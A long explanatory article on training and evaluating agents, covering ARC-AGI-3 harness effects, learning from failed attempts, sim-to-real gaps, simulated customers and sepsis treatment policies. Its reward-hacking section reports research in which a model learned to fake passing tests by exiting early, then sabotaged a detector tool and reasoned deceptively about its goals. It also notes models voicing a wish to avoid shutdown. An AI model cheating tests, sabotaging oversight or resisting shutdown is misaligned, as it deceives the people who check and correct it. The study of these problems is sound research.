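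People can solve all the games, but not everyone solves every game efficiently. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release was about 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores. In September, OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the same games with the same kind of test program, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different test program.

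### What changed between the harnesses

The test program, called a harness, shows the model each screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls how much of the past remains available to the model. Two harnesses can therefore turn the same game into different decision problems for the same model.

After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI examined the official harness. The model writes private reasoning before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 screens if each of a screen's 4,096 cells takes one character. A discovery from the start of a long game was therefore lost unless the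 model had put it in its notes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both features. The company kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the low score was partly due to its loss of memory.

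The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores use one standard setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. A shared harness suits ranking models, but an engineer who wants to know how a product will behave should test it with the memory it will have in use. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of result. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

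The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different settings for how much reasoning it does before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. Reasoning appears to help on the Standard harness largely because the model has to reconstruct what it has lost. Oddly, the "none" reasoning setting beats "low" on that harness. A model that does no private reasoning may write more of its thinking in the notes, which are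 kept, but ARC Prize did not test this.

On the Standard harness, scores rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in about two months, an eightfold increase that memory settings don't explain. Press coverage often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW made the same comparison and later corrected it for this reason.

### Building a model of the game

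When playing a new game, Astra kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which actions had to come next, in a compact notation it invented as it played. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen.

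This is stronger evidence of a world model than the theorem by Richens and colleagues provides, because the agent wrote the model down, tested it and planned with it, so nobody had to infer it from the agent's choices.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that requires a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. Without changing any model's parameters, they report 95.4% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% with the official harness, and 99.0% with two of Anthropic's models. ARC Prize has not verified the scores, and the researchers' rule for rerunning games favors Schema slightly. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This would raise the average even if the second model or setting were no stronger. For example,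 if each run of a game is equally likely to score 60 or 100, a single run averages 80, but the result under this rule averages 90.

In its runs with maximum reasoning and the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

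### Later scores

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 20, 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The table omits the harness used for each score. It evidently mixes scores from different harnesses, because it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above Astra's best result on the Standard harness, but GPT-5.6 at its Standard score of 7.8%.

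Many recent models still do very badly. In the same table, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, a DeepSeek model from October scored 5.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, close to the 83.9% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet scored 72.4% on the games. Being able to work out a rule from fixed examples doesn't guarantee being able to find one by acting, though part of the difference could again come from the harness.

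The best models may still struggle in unfamiliar environments, even if they score highly on ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. An action in these games always has the same effect, so a model can learn it from one observation, whereas the lift beside the footbridge might work on Monday and not on Tuesday. Since 25 of the games are public, the company that trained a model may also have given it practice on similar ones. A high score shows that a model can master a new game of this kind, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning or from the game's resemblance to its training.

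### Learning from a failed attempt

In a game with many levels, the agent can use what it learned on one level in the next. An agent that fails an entire task and starts again needs to carry information from one attempt to another, either in a memory or in the model's parameters. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that build up a memory of past experience from agents that improve through reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters.

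The best-known early method used only memory. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues (2023) prompted a model that had failed a task to write a short account of what went wrong, then gave it that account on the next attempt. On AlfWorld, their agent solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. However, the model had not been trained to write useful reflections, and if it misidentified the step that caused the failure, the next attempt started with bad advice.

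Memory can also pass from one model to another. Agno, which makes software for building agents, reports that in its own test, notes written by GPT-5.6 raised a smaller model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 37.3 to 96.4. The notes were about the same games, so the result mainly shows how much of the difficulty is in working out the rules. It doesn't show that the smaller model became better at exploring.

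*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reflect on its mistakes. When the model failed a task, Bensal and colleagues had it write a reflection and try again. If the second attempt succeeded, they rewarded only the tokens in the reflection, so that the model learned to write useful reflections rather than memorize answers. They reported gains of up to 34.7% in writing equations and 18.1% in calling software functions.

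Other methods score a series of attempts together, which can change what the agent should do on the first one. Suppose a program has a fault with five equally likely causes, and in each attempt the agent can either repair one suspected cause or run a diagnosis that identifies the real one. If each attempt is scored separately, a repair earns 0.2 on average and a diagnosis earns nothing, so training teaches the agent not to diagnose. Suppose instead that the agent gets two attempts scored together, stops if the first succeeds, and receives 0.9 rather than 1 for succeeding on the second.

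| Plan for two attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Try the same repair twice | 0.20 |
| Try one repair, then a different one | 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.38 |
| Diagnose, then repair the real cause | 0.90 |

When an agent gets several attempts at a task, using the first to diagnose the problem can score highest overall, even if doing so guarantees that the first attempt fails. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents on this principle. The model attempts the same task several times with its earlier attempts and reflections still visible, and when a later attempt succeeds, the exploration that came before it is also rewarded. The paper reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop.

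In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a conference in 2025, Aviral Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained to make two attempts at a problem could still learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it. This strategy earns full reward on problems the model has mastered, and the image classifier failed in the same way. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for improving between the first and second attempts and a penalty for making a correct answer worse. Because a model could earn the bonus by deliberately failing the first time, they began with a stage of training that kept the first answers close to the original model's.

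All of these methods need a signal that the attempt failed and a way to start again. A coding agent has both when it can run tests on a copy of the program. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account has neither unless someone tells it about the mistake and the bank can reverse the payment. For such tasks, knowing when to ask before acting is more useful than being able to recover on a second attempt.

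### When the reward teaches cheating

Practice can also teach an agent behavior its designers did not intend. The CoastRunners boat's habit of circling had little effect beyond one lagoon in the game, but a language model that learns to cheat on coding exercises may carry that habit into answering questions, operating tools and working on other people's software.

Under GRPO, cheating gets its largest advantage on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and an eighth passes by tricking the test program, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. On an easy task where six honest attempts pass and one fails, a cheating attempt that passes gets only +0.38, the same as the honest successes. A rare trick can therefore spread quickly on tasks that the model has not learned to solve honestly.

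MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about some ways of cheating, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be open to these tricks. One trick was to end the program early with the exit code for success, so that the test program recorded a pass although the tests had not run.

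The model learned to cheat on coding exercises, as expected. At about the same point, its scores worsened on unrelated tests, such as whether it would cooperate with malicious people or reason about harmful goals. Nobody had trained it to sabotage or deceive, but when the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they simply asked about its goals, it produced deceptive reasoning in about half its responses, planning to appear better behaved than it was.

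Bad habits may transfer to new environments more readily than skills. Comparing this result with those of Xi and colleagues can't establish that, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. But there is reason to expect it, because an agent needs to know how WebShop works to shop well there, whereas a general readiness to deceive requires no knowledge of the new environment beyond what the model already has.

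### Remedies for the spread

Ordinary safety training only partly reduced the misbehavior. After Anthropic's researchers rewarded good behavior in chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Testing it only in conversation would have missed this. Similarly, in CoinRun, tests on levels resembling the training levels could not show whether an agent had learned the right goal or the wrong one. Safety training that covered a wider range of situations, including agentic tasks, worked better.

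Another remedy is to keep the model from learning to cheat, by repairing the environments or penalizing the tricks. On hard tasks, penalties work only if the detector is very good. If it catches 80% of cheating attempts and gives them a reward of 0 instead of 1, cheating still earns 0.2 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 on average if it succeeds half the time, but only 0.05 if it succeeds 5% of the time. Training against a detector can also favor tricks that the detector misses.

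In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers added a line to the model's training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehavior on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

This comparison is the most informative part of the study because the tasks, tricks and rewards stayed the same. Cheating alone can't account for most of the spread to other misconduct, since what the model learned depended on whether cheating broke the rules. The researchers argue that human-written text links cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating strengthens that misconduct too, while permitted cheating lacks those associations. This fits the result, but the experiment doesn't directly show what changed inside the network.

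Inoculation does not stop the model from learning to cheat, so a developer who wants working software still has to fix the tests. The developer also has to suspect in advance that an environment rewards cheating, although a general instruction might cover tricks that nobody has found yet.

### How far the result reaches

The training environments were real, but the researchers made cheating more likely than usual by choosing environments with known weaknesses and giving the model descriptions of the tricks. The study is therefore much better evidence that cheating can lead to wider misconduct than of how often it does. The 12% sabotage rate comes from a test designed to give this model an opportunity for sabotage, so it is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

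Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the coding environments belong to Anthropic. Two studies from earlier in 2025 support the general idea with a simpler method. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues used examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as gaming a grader's criteria for a piece of writing, and the resulting models also expressed a wish to avoid shutdown.

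Both studies trained models to copy written examples, so neither shows that trial and error would have produced the same behavior. In the Anthropic experiment, training rewarded cheating in the model's own attempts, which is closer to how developers train agents. But that model had already been trained on documents describing the tricks, so it had less to discover than a model that starts without them. A stronger test would leave out the hints, train several models from different companies in environments whose weaknesses nobody had listed, and measure wider misconduct before and after each model first learned to cheat.

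## Measurements of simulators against the real world

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents in software that resembled their training environment. To measure the sim-to-real gap, researchers also have to run the agent in the real world. Engineers have long done this with robots, and researchers have more recently made similar comparisons for language-model agents, in one case by replacing simulated customers with people.

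### Why walking transfers better than hammering

In March 2025, the robotics company Figure described how it had taught a humanoid robot to walk. It trained a digital copy of the robot in a physics simulator, using reinforcement learning over millions of attempts. Kai Williams reported in the newsletter Understanding AI in September 2026 that the simulator produced years of practice in a few hours, and that the physical robot could then walk too. This is Figure's own account, but nearly every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches walking this way, which suggests that it works reasonably often.

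In Understanding AI in November 2026, Timothy B. Lee relays an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor stays still whatever the robot does, so a simulator for walking mostly has to model the robot's own body, which the engineers built and can measure. Small errors in the simulated floor also tend to matter little, because the robot can correct its balance at the next step.

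A simulator for hammering has to model the friction between the fingers and the handle accurately, because the hammer shifts in the hand during the swing and when it hits the nail. If a finger presses with 10 newtons and the simulated friction coefficient is 0.6, that contact can resist a sideways pull of 6 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.4, it can resist only 4. A swing that pulls with 5 newtons then leaves the hammer in the simulated hand but makes it slip out of the real one. The agent had no reason to learn a firmer grip, because 10 newtons was enough in every practice episode.

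Hammering is also hard to learn by trial and error. Williams describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot failed to learn the task when rewarded only for complete success. With extra rewards along the way, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better. Lee uses this example to illustrate the sim-to-real gap, but the experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it can't show how well either technique would have worked on a real robot.

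### Domain randomization

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a real surface, so they train the agent on many possible values. This is domain randomization, the method that the maze experiments applied to game levels. For a robot, it works as follows:

1. Choose a range for each quantity that the simulator may have wrong. The delivery robot's designers might let friction vary from 0.2 to 0.8 and the delay in the motors from 0 to 100 milliseconds.
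2. At the start of each episode, draw a random value from every range and set the simulator to those values, without telling the agent.
3. Run the episode and update the policy in the usual way.
4. Repeat with new values until the policy does well across the ranges, then install it on the real robot.

If the real friction and delay fall within the ranges, the real town is much like one more random draw. The method helps less with things the simulator leaves out, such as a handle that bends. Engineers partly make up for this by pushing simulated objects at random, as a stand-in for forces they can't model. Adaptive versions widen the ranges as the agent improves or adjust them using real-world results (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, *AgentRobustBench*, 2026).

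Domain randomization has worked with real tools, including hammers. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trained a five-fingered robot hand on simulated objects, each with a handle and a head of random size and density. The agent practised moving them to random positions and angles. The training also included random delays, noise in the agent's estimate of the object's position, and random forces on the objects. In 120 trials, the real hand then followed movements from human videos with 12 tools it had never practised with. It did best with erasers, which it did not have to turn in its fingers. It did better with a 36-gram claw hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, and both are lighter than an ordinary carpenter's hammer.

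Kedia and colleagues measured the share of target positions that a tool reached to within 2 cm, not whether the hammer drove in a nail. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee success at tasks with large forces. Their result is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn in simulation to pick up, turn and swing a light hammer, but not that it can learn to hit a nail hard. The robot also had difficulties besides contact forces. The camera system lost track of the tool in 43.7% of failures, the robot dropped the tool in 34.5%, and most of the rest came from not turning it far enough.

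In another set of experiments, domain randomization did much worse on tool use. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports success rates in simulation and on a real robot for three methods. Plain randomization uses fixed ranges, and automatic randomization widens them as the agent improves. The paper's own method tunes the ranges with a large pretrained model and also combines several kinds of sensing.

| Task and method | Simulation | Real robot | Gap |
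|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, plain | 93.2% | 71.5% | 21.7 |
| Pick and place, automatic | 94.1% | 78.2% | 15.9 |
| Pick and place, paper's method | 96.8% | 92.3% | 4.5 |
| Tool use, plain | 57.8% | 28.4% | 29.4 |
| Tool use, automatic | 56.2% | 38.2% | 18.0 |
| Tool use, paper's method | 77.2% | 67.8% | 9.4 |

With plain randomization, the robot's real-world success rate was about three-quarters of its simulated rate at picking and placing, but only half at tool use. The drop from simulation to reality accounts for less than half of the real-world tool-use failures, because the policy already failed in 42% of simulated attempts. The paper's method did much better both in simulation and in the real world, but it changed the sensing as well as the randomization, so the table does not show which change helped.

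A low score on a real robot can come from a hard task as well as from a poor simulator. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies, trained only on simulated data, on a real robot arm. The best policy succeeded in 25% of attempts overall, with task success rates ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. The tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty in simulation. The real-robot percentages are rough because each task had only ten attempts.

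### The price of a wider range

A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but a policy that has to work across the whole range may do worse in any one place. The delivery robot's braking distance is

speed² / (2 × friction × gravity)

To stop within one metre, the robot can drive at up to 4 metres per second when friction is 0.8, as on a dry road, but only 2 when it is 0.2. If the penalty for running over a kerb is large enough, the best single speed for the whole range is 2 metres per second. Extending the range to include ice, with friction of 0.05, lowers the best speed to 1 metre per second, and the robot then drives that slowly even in summer.

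The robot can avoid most of this loss if it can work out what it is driving on, for example by braking gently at the start of a trip. Kedia and colleagues similarly gave their policy a memory so that it could infer a tool's physical properties from how the tool moved. In simulation, their policy, which had trained on many objects, matched specialists on the one tool and movement each had trained on, and did far better than them when either changed.

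*DexSim2Real* reports that going from fixed to automatic ranges lowered simulated success at tool use by 1.6 percentage points but raised real success by 9.8 points. An engineer who compared only the simulated results would have chosen the fixed ranges, which did worse in the real world.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

Instead of widening the ranges, engineers can use a little real data to bring the simulator closer to reality. Liu and colleagues recommend grounding methods, which learn how simulated results differ from real ones. One of these, grounded action transformation, which Josiah Hanna and Peter Stone introduced in 2017, changes the commands that reach the simulator:

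corrected command = the command that gives, in the simulator, the result that the agent's command would have in reality

Suppose a few real trips show that when the delivery robot's policy commands a turn of 30 degrees, the robot turns only 24. During training, the program then passes 24 degrees to the simulator whenever the agent commands 30. Because the simulated turns now fall short as the real ones do, the agent learns to command 37.5 degrees when it needs 30.

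Correcting the simulator with data from real trips can take much less real data than learning the whole task on the road, because the simulator still provides most of the experience. But the correction is reliable only for conditions that the real trips included. If the robot made those trips at walking pace, they contain no data about skidding, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator may choose to drive faster. The engineers then have the same coverage problem as with the couriers' logs. They can reduce it by collecting new trips with the new policy and correcting the simulator again.

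Liu and colleagues suggest a similar correction for language-model agents, in which a learned model would turn the tidy replies of simulated tools into the timeouts and partial answers that real tools produce. They propose this for future research and report no test of it.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers often test language-model agents on simulated people because real conversations are slow and expensive to arrange. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have good ways to check whether simulated environments work correctly but have done much less to measure how closely they resemble reality.

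*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this for customer service. The researchers used τ-bench, which tests an agent on requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an air purifier. Another language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers instead, in 165 tasks, and compared their conversations with those of 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

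Their similarity index averages six scores out of 100. Four of these cover the customer's behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. For a behavior such as politeness, the score is

100 × 2 × (the lower of the two rates) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

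GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of them, so 92.7 is a more realistic ceiling than 100. About two-fifths of the difference comes from communication style, where DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people 87.4. On the agent's success rates, DeepSeek scored 88.1 and people 91.9. A simulator can therefore write very differently from a person and still estimate fairly accurately how often an agent succeeds.

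The simulated customers mostly made the agent's job too easy. They gave more information at the start, in full sentences, and were more cooperative when something went wrong. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, the person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o took three. In another, the agent brought up a flight reservation for the wrong trip. The person kept objecting, but GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to it.

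The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, it failed about two-fifths less often than it did with people. With four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

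Using a more capable model or a better prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 on the index, below the smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express some uncertainty. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

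τ-bench decides whether the agent succeeded by checking the final state of a database, and its verdicts often disagreed with those of the people. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either side could be wrong. A customer may not notice an incorrect entry in the database, and the automatic check may reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect. An agent that trained on this check could therefore learn to satisfy the database without satisfying the customer.

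The participants were playing a role and had no flight of their own to change. They all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their main language. Real customers could be more impatient or harder to understand, in which case the true gap would be larger.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how simulated customers affect an agent's test score. They did not train any agents, so their results do not show how much worse an agent would serve people after practising on simulated customers. An agent that practises on customers who always volunteer their details would probably not learn to ask for them, but it could still learn the airline's rules and how to use the booking system.

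### Requests in other languages

In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) measured the increase in GPT-5's error rate mentioned earlier, from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. They translated the request but not the tools, so copying a Chinese value from the request into an English-only field counted as an error.

To check how much this copying mattered, Luo and colleagues also tested Chinese requests that kept the key values in English. Several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors on these, in some cases no more than they made on requests entirely in English. Most of the added errors in Chinese therefore came from what the models entered into the tools, not from misunderstanding the customer. In Igbo, the models copied fewer foreign words into the tools but misunderstood more requests.

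Luo and colleagues tested three simple remedies: telling the model to enter values in English, translating the request before the model saw it, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought performance back to the English level. Translation sometimes produced a reasonable English phrase instead of the exact one the tool expected. For Igbo, translating often helped little and could make results worse.

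The scoring counted even a harmless synonym as an error, and the models had only one turn, so they could not read an error message and try again. The 28.5% is therefore the error rate for tools that reject synonyms and allow no retries. Paraphrasing the English requests also raised the error rate substantially. The comparison is good evidence that tests in English overestimate how reliable an agent will be for Chinese-speaking customers, but it does not give the failure rate of a deployed service. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) separates the possible causes further by scoring each stage of a tool call only if the model got the earlier stages right.

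### Unreliable tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested 21 language models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented software fault or an earlier study. Typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, temporary faults such as timeouts by roughly 30%, and misleading names or descriptions that affect the choice of tool by roughly 40%. Most of the models were small, and larger ones were not reliably more robust.

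The researchers made the first tool call fail in every test of temporary faults, so the 30% drop in accuracy does not describe ordinary use. If each task needs one call and 2% of calls time out, the same weakness lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6%. But in a task with 50 calls, the agent would hit at least one timeout about 64% of the time.

They also tried domain randomization on a model with 3 billion parameters, training it with GRPO on tasks that contained 16 of the disturbances but not the temporary faults. Compared with a version trained on clean tasks, it still closed about 27% of the accuracy gap caused by temporary faults. On undisturbed tasks, it scored 64.3%, against 63.8% for the other version. Training with disturbances therefore caused no visible drop in accuracy on undisturbed tasks, but each score had a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points, so the test could have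 missed a moderate drop.

This experiment supports using domain randomization for language-model agents, but it tested them only against simulated faults. Each fault is realistic on its own, but real services may combine faults in other ways or fail halfway through a long task. Only a test on live services could measure the remaining gap between simulated and real conditions.

### Whether the gap limits office work

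Lee argues that the sim-to-real gap will slow AI in most office professions. He says agents have improved quickly at programming and mathematics because these have exact rules that a training environment can reproduce. For example, mathematicians are likely to accept a proof written in the formal language Lean if a program has verified it. Most other office work involves dealing with people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that agents will transform law, finance or social work in 2027 as they transformed programming in 2026.

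The best score on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. In these tasks, the model starts with a set of documents and produces a new one. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can draft a report from the right files, but weak evidence that it could get those files from a reluctant client.

Some roboticists think that simulators do not have to be accurate if they are varied enough. Ranjay Krishna told Williams that his group at the Allen Institute for AI had bet on this approach. The group generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 environments, and a real robot then completed several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The group did not attempt tasks with cloth, rope or tightly fitting parts. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, similarly expects that an agent that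 can adapt to enough simulated situations will adapt to real ones. Most of the experts Williams interviewed were less optimistic.

A related view is that robots can learn core skills in an imperfect simulator and refine them through real practice. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes robots that practised physical tasks such as installing a microchip while researchers moved the parts or forced a gripper to drop them. By the end of training, the robots succeeded every time, and they were faster and more accurate than robots that only copied the same amount of demonstration data. This shows that real practice can make a robot very reliable at a particular task, but not how much a simulator could have contributed, because these robots started from human demonstrations.

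Lee says that real practice for robots is much slower and more expensive than simulation, but he does not claim that it fails. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Michigan Public (2025) that collecting as much real-world data for robots as chatbots have learned from would take 100,000 years at the current rate. That calculation matters less if simulation has already taught the robot most of its skills, because it then needs real data only for what the simulator got wrong. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much real practice is still needed and what it costs.

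The study of simulated customers supports Lee's premise that simulated people differ from real ones. It supports his conclusion less strongly, because GPT-5.2 still completed nearly two-thirds of the tasks with people, and some simulators predicted its success rate fairly well. To test the conclusion directly, researchers would have to train an agent on simulated customers and then count how many real conversations it needs before it serves people equally well.

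That number probably differs between professions, and so do the delay and risk involved in each conversation. A company can put an agent in thousands of customer-service chats at once and find out within minutes whether a refund went through. An agent that drafts contracts might wait years for the dispute that reveals a bad clause, and real clients would bear the risk in the meantime. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing for work like contract law than for customer service, even though both involve people whom nobody can simulate well.

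## Studies of treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers are not allowed to let an agent experiment with drug doses on critically ill patients, so they use hospital records instead. They have to learn a policy from the treatment decisions that clinicians made, and evaluate it on such records before anyone uses it to treat patients.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Every few hours, intensive-care doctors decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Too much fluid can harm the organs later, and doctors may not know for days whether the patient will live.

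### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented an agent for sepsis treatment decisions. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive-care stays at one Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other US hospitals.

The study used up to 72 hours of each stay, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorted the patients' measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into 750 groups, and each group served as a state. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The agent received 100 points if the patient survived, lost 100 if the patient died, and received nothing before that. The discount factor was 0.99.

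The researchers counted how often each treatment led from one state to another and calculated the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times, so the agent could choose only treatments that doctors used reasonably often. They built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit.

In the test hospitals, this policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have raised vasopressor use from 17% of the time to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

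These values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, use a rough conversion that amounts to

value ≈ γ^T × (100 − 200 × death rate)

where T is the number of steps in a typical stay. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that the test hospitals recorded. The agent's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Even without any discounting, it would be about 8%. Either would be an astonishing result for adjusting the doses of two standard treatments, which is a good reason to suspect the estimate.

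### Weighting the patients who match

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would do. The simplest method is to simulate patients with the model that the agent learned from, but this tends to overestimate the agent's performance. When Gottesman and colleagues tried it on a similar sepsis problem, they estimated a value of about 70 for the policy that was best under the model, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 over a stay of average length.

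Importance weighting, the importance sampling described earlier for couriers' trips, uses real patients instead. A patient's weight is the product over all their decisions of

(new policy's probability of the treatment given) / (doctors' probability of that treatment)

Suppose the new policy always recommends a single treatment, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. Each decision that agrees with the policy doubles the patient's weight. A single disagreement makes the weight zero, because the policy would never have chosen that treatment. With 20,000 records, the expected number of patients who match at every decision is

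10 decisions: 20,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 20

20 decisions: 20,000 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.02

After ten decisions, each matching patient has a weight of 1,024. If 17 of 20 survive, the estimated survival rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 20 decisions, about 98% of datasets this size would contain no match. The example assumes each agreement is independent of the others. If doctors who agree with the policy once tend to agree again, there will be more matches, but the matching patients may be less typical.

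The basic estimate divides the weighted total by the number of patients. It is correct on average but can be impossible in any one dataset. If chance produced 30 matches instead of 20 and 26 of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate would be 26 × 1,024 / 20,000, or 133%. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the total of the weights instead. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias when there are few matches. Gottesman and colleagues found that the basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they warn that this should also lower confidence in estimates from weighted importance sampling.

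The calculation also needs the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment, which weren't recorded and have to be estimated. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, calls the accuracy of this estimate critical. If doctors choose a treatment half the time but the researchers estimate 40%, a patient whose treatment matches the learned policy ten times gets a weight about nine times too high. In the weighted version, the error would cancel out if it were the same for every patient, but not if it mainly affected the sickest patients.

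### A test on 25 patients

Gottesman and colleagues' test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy, so the estimate depended on those 25 alone. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

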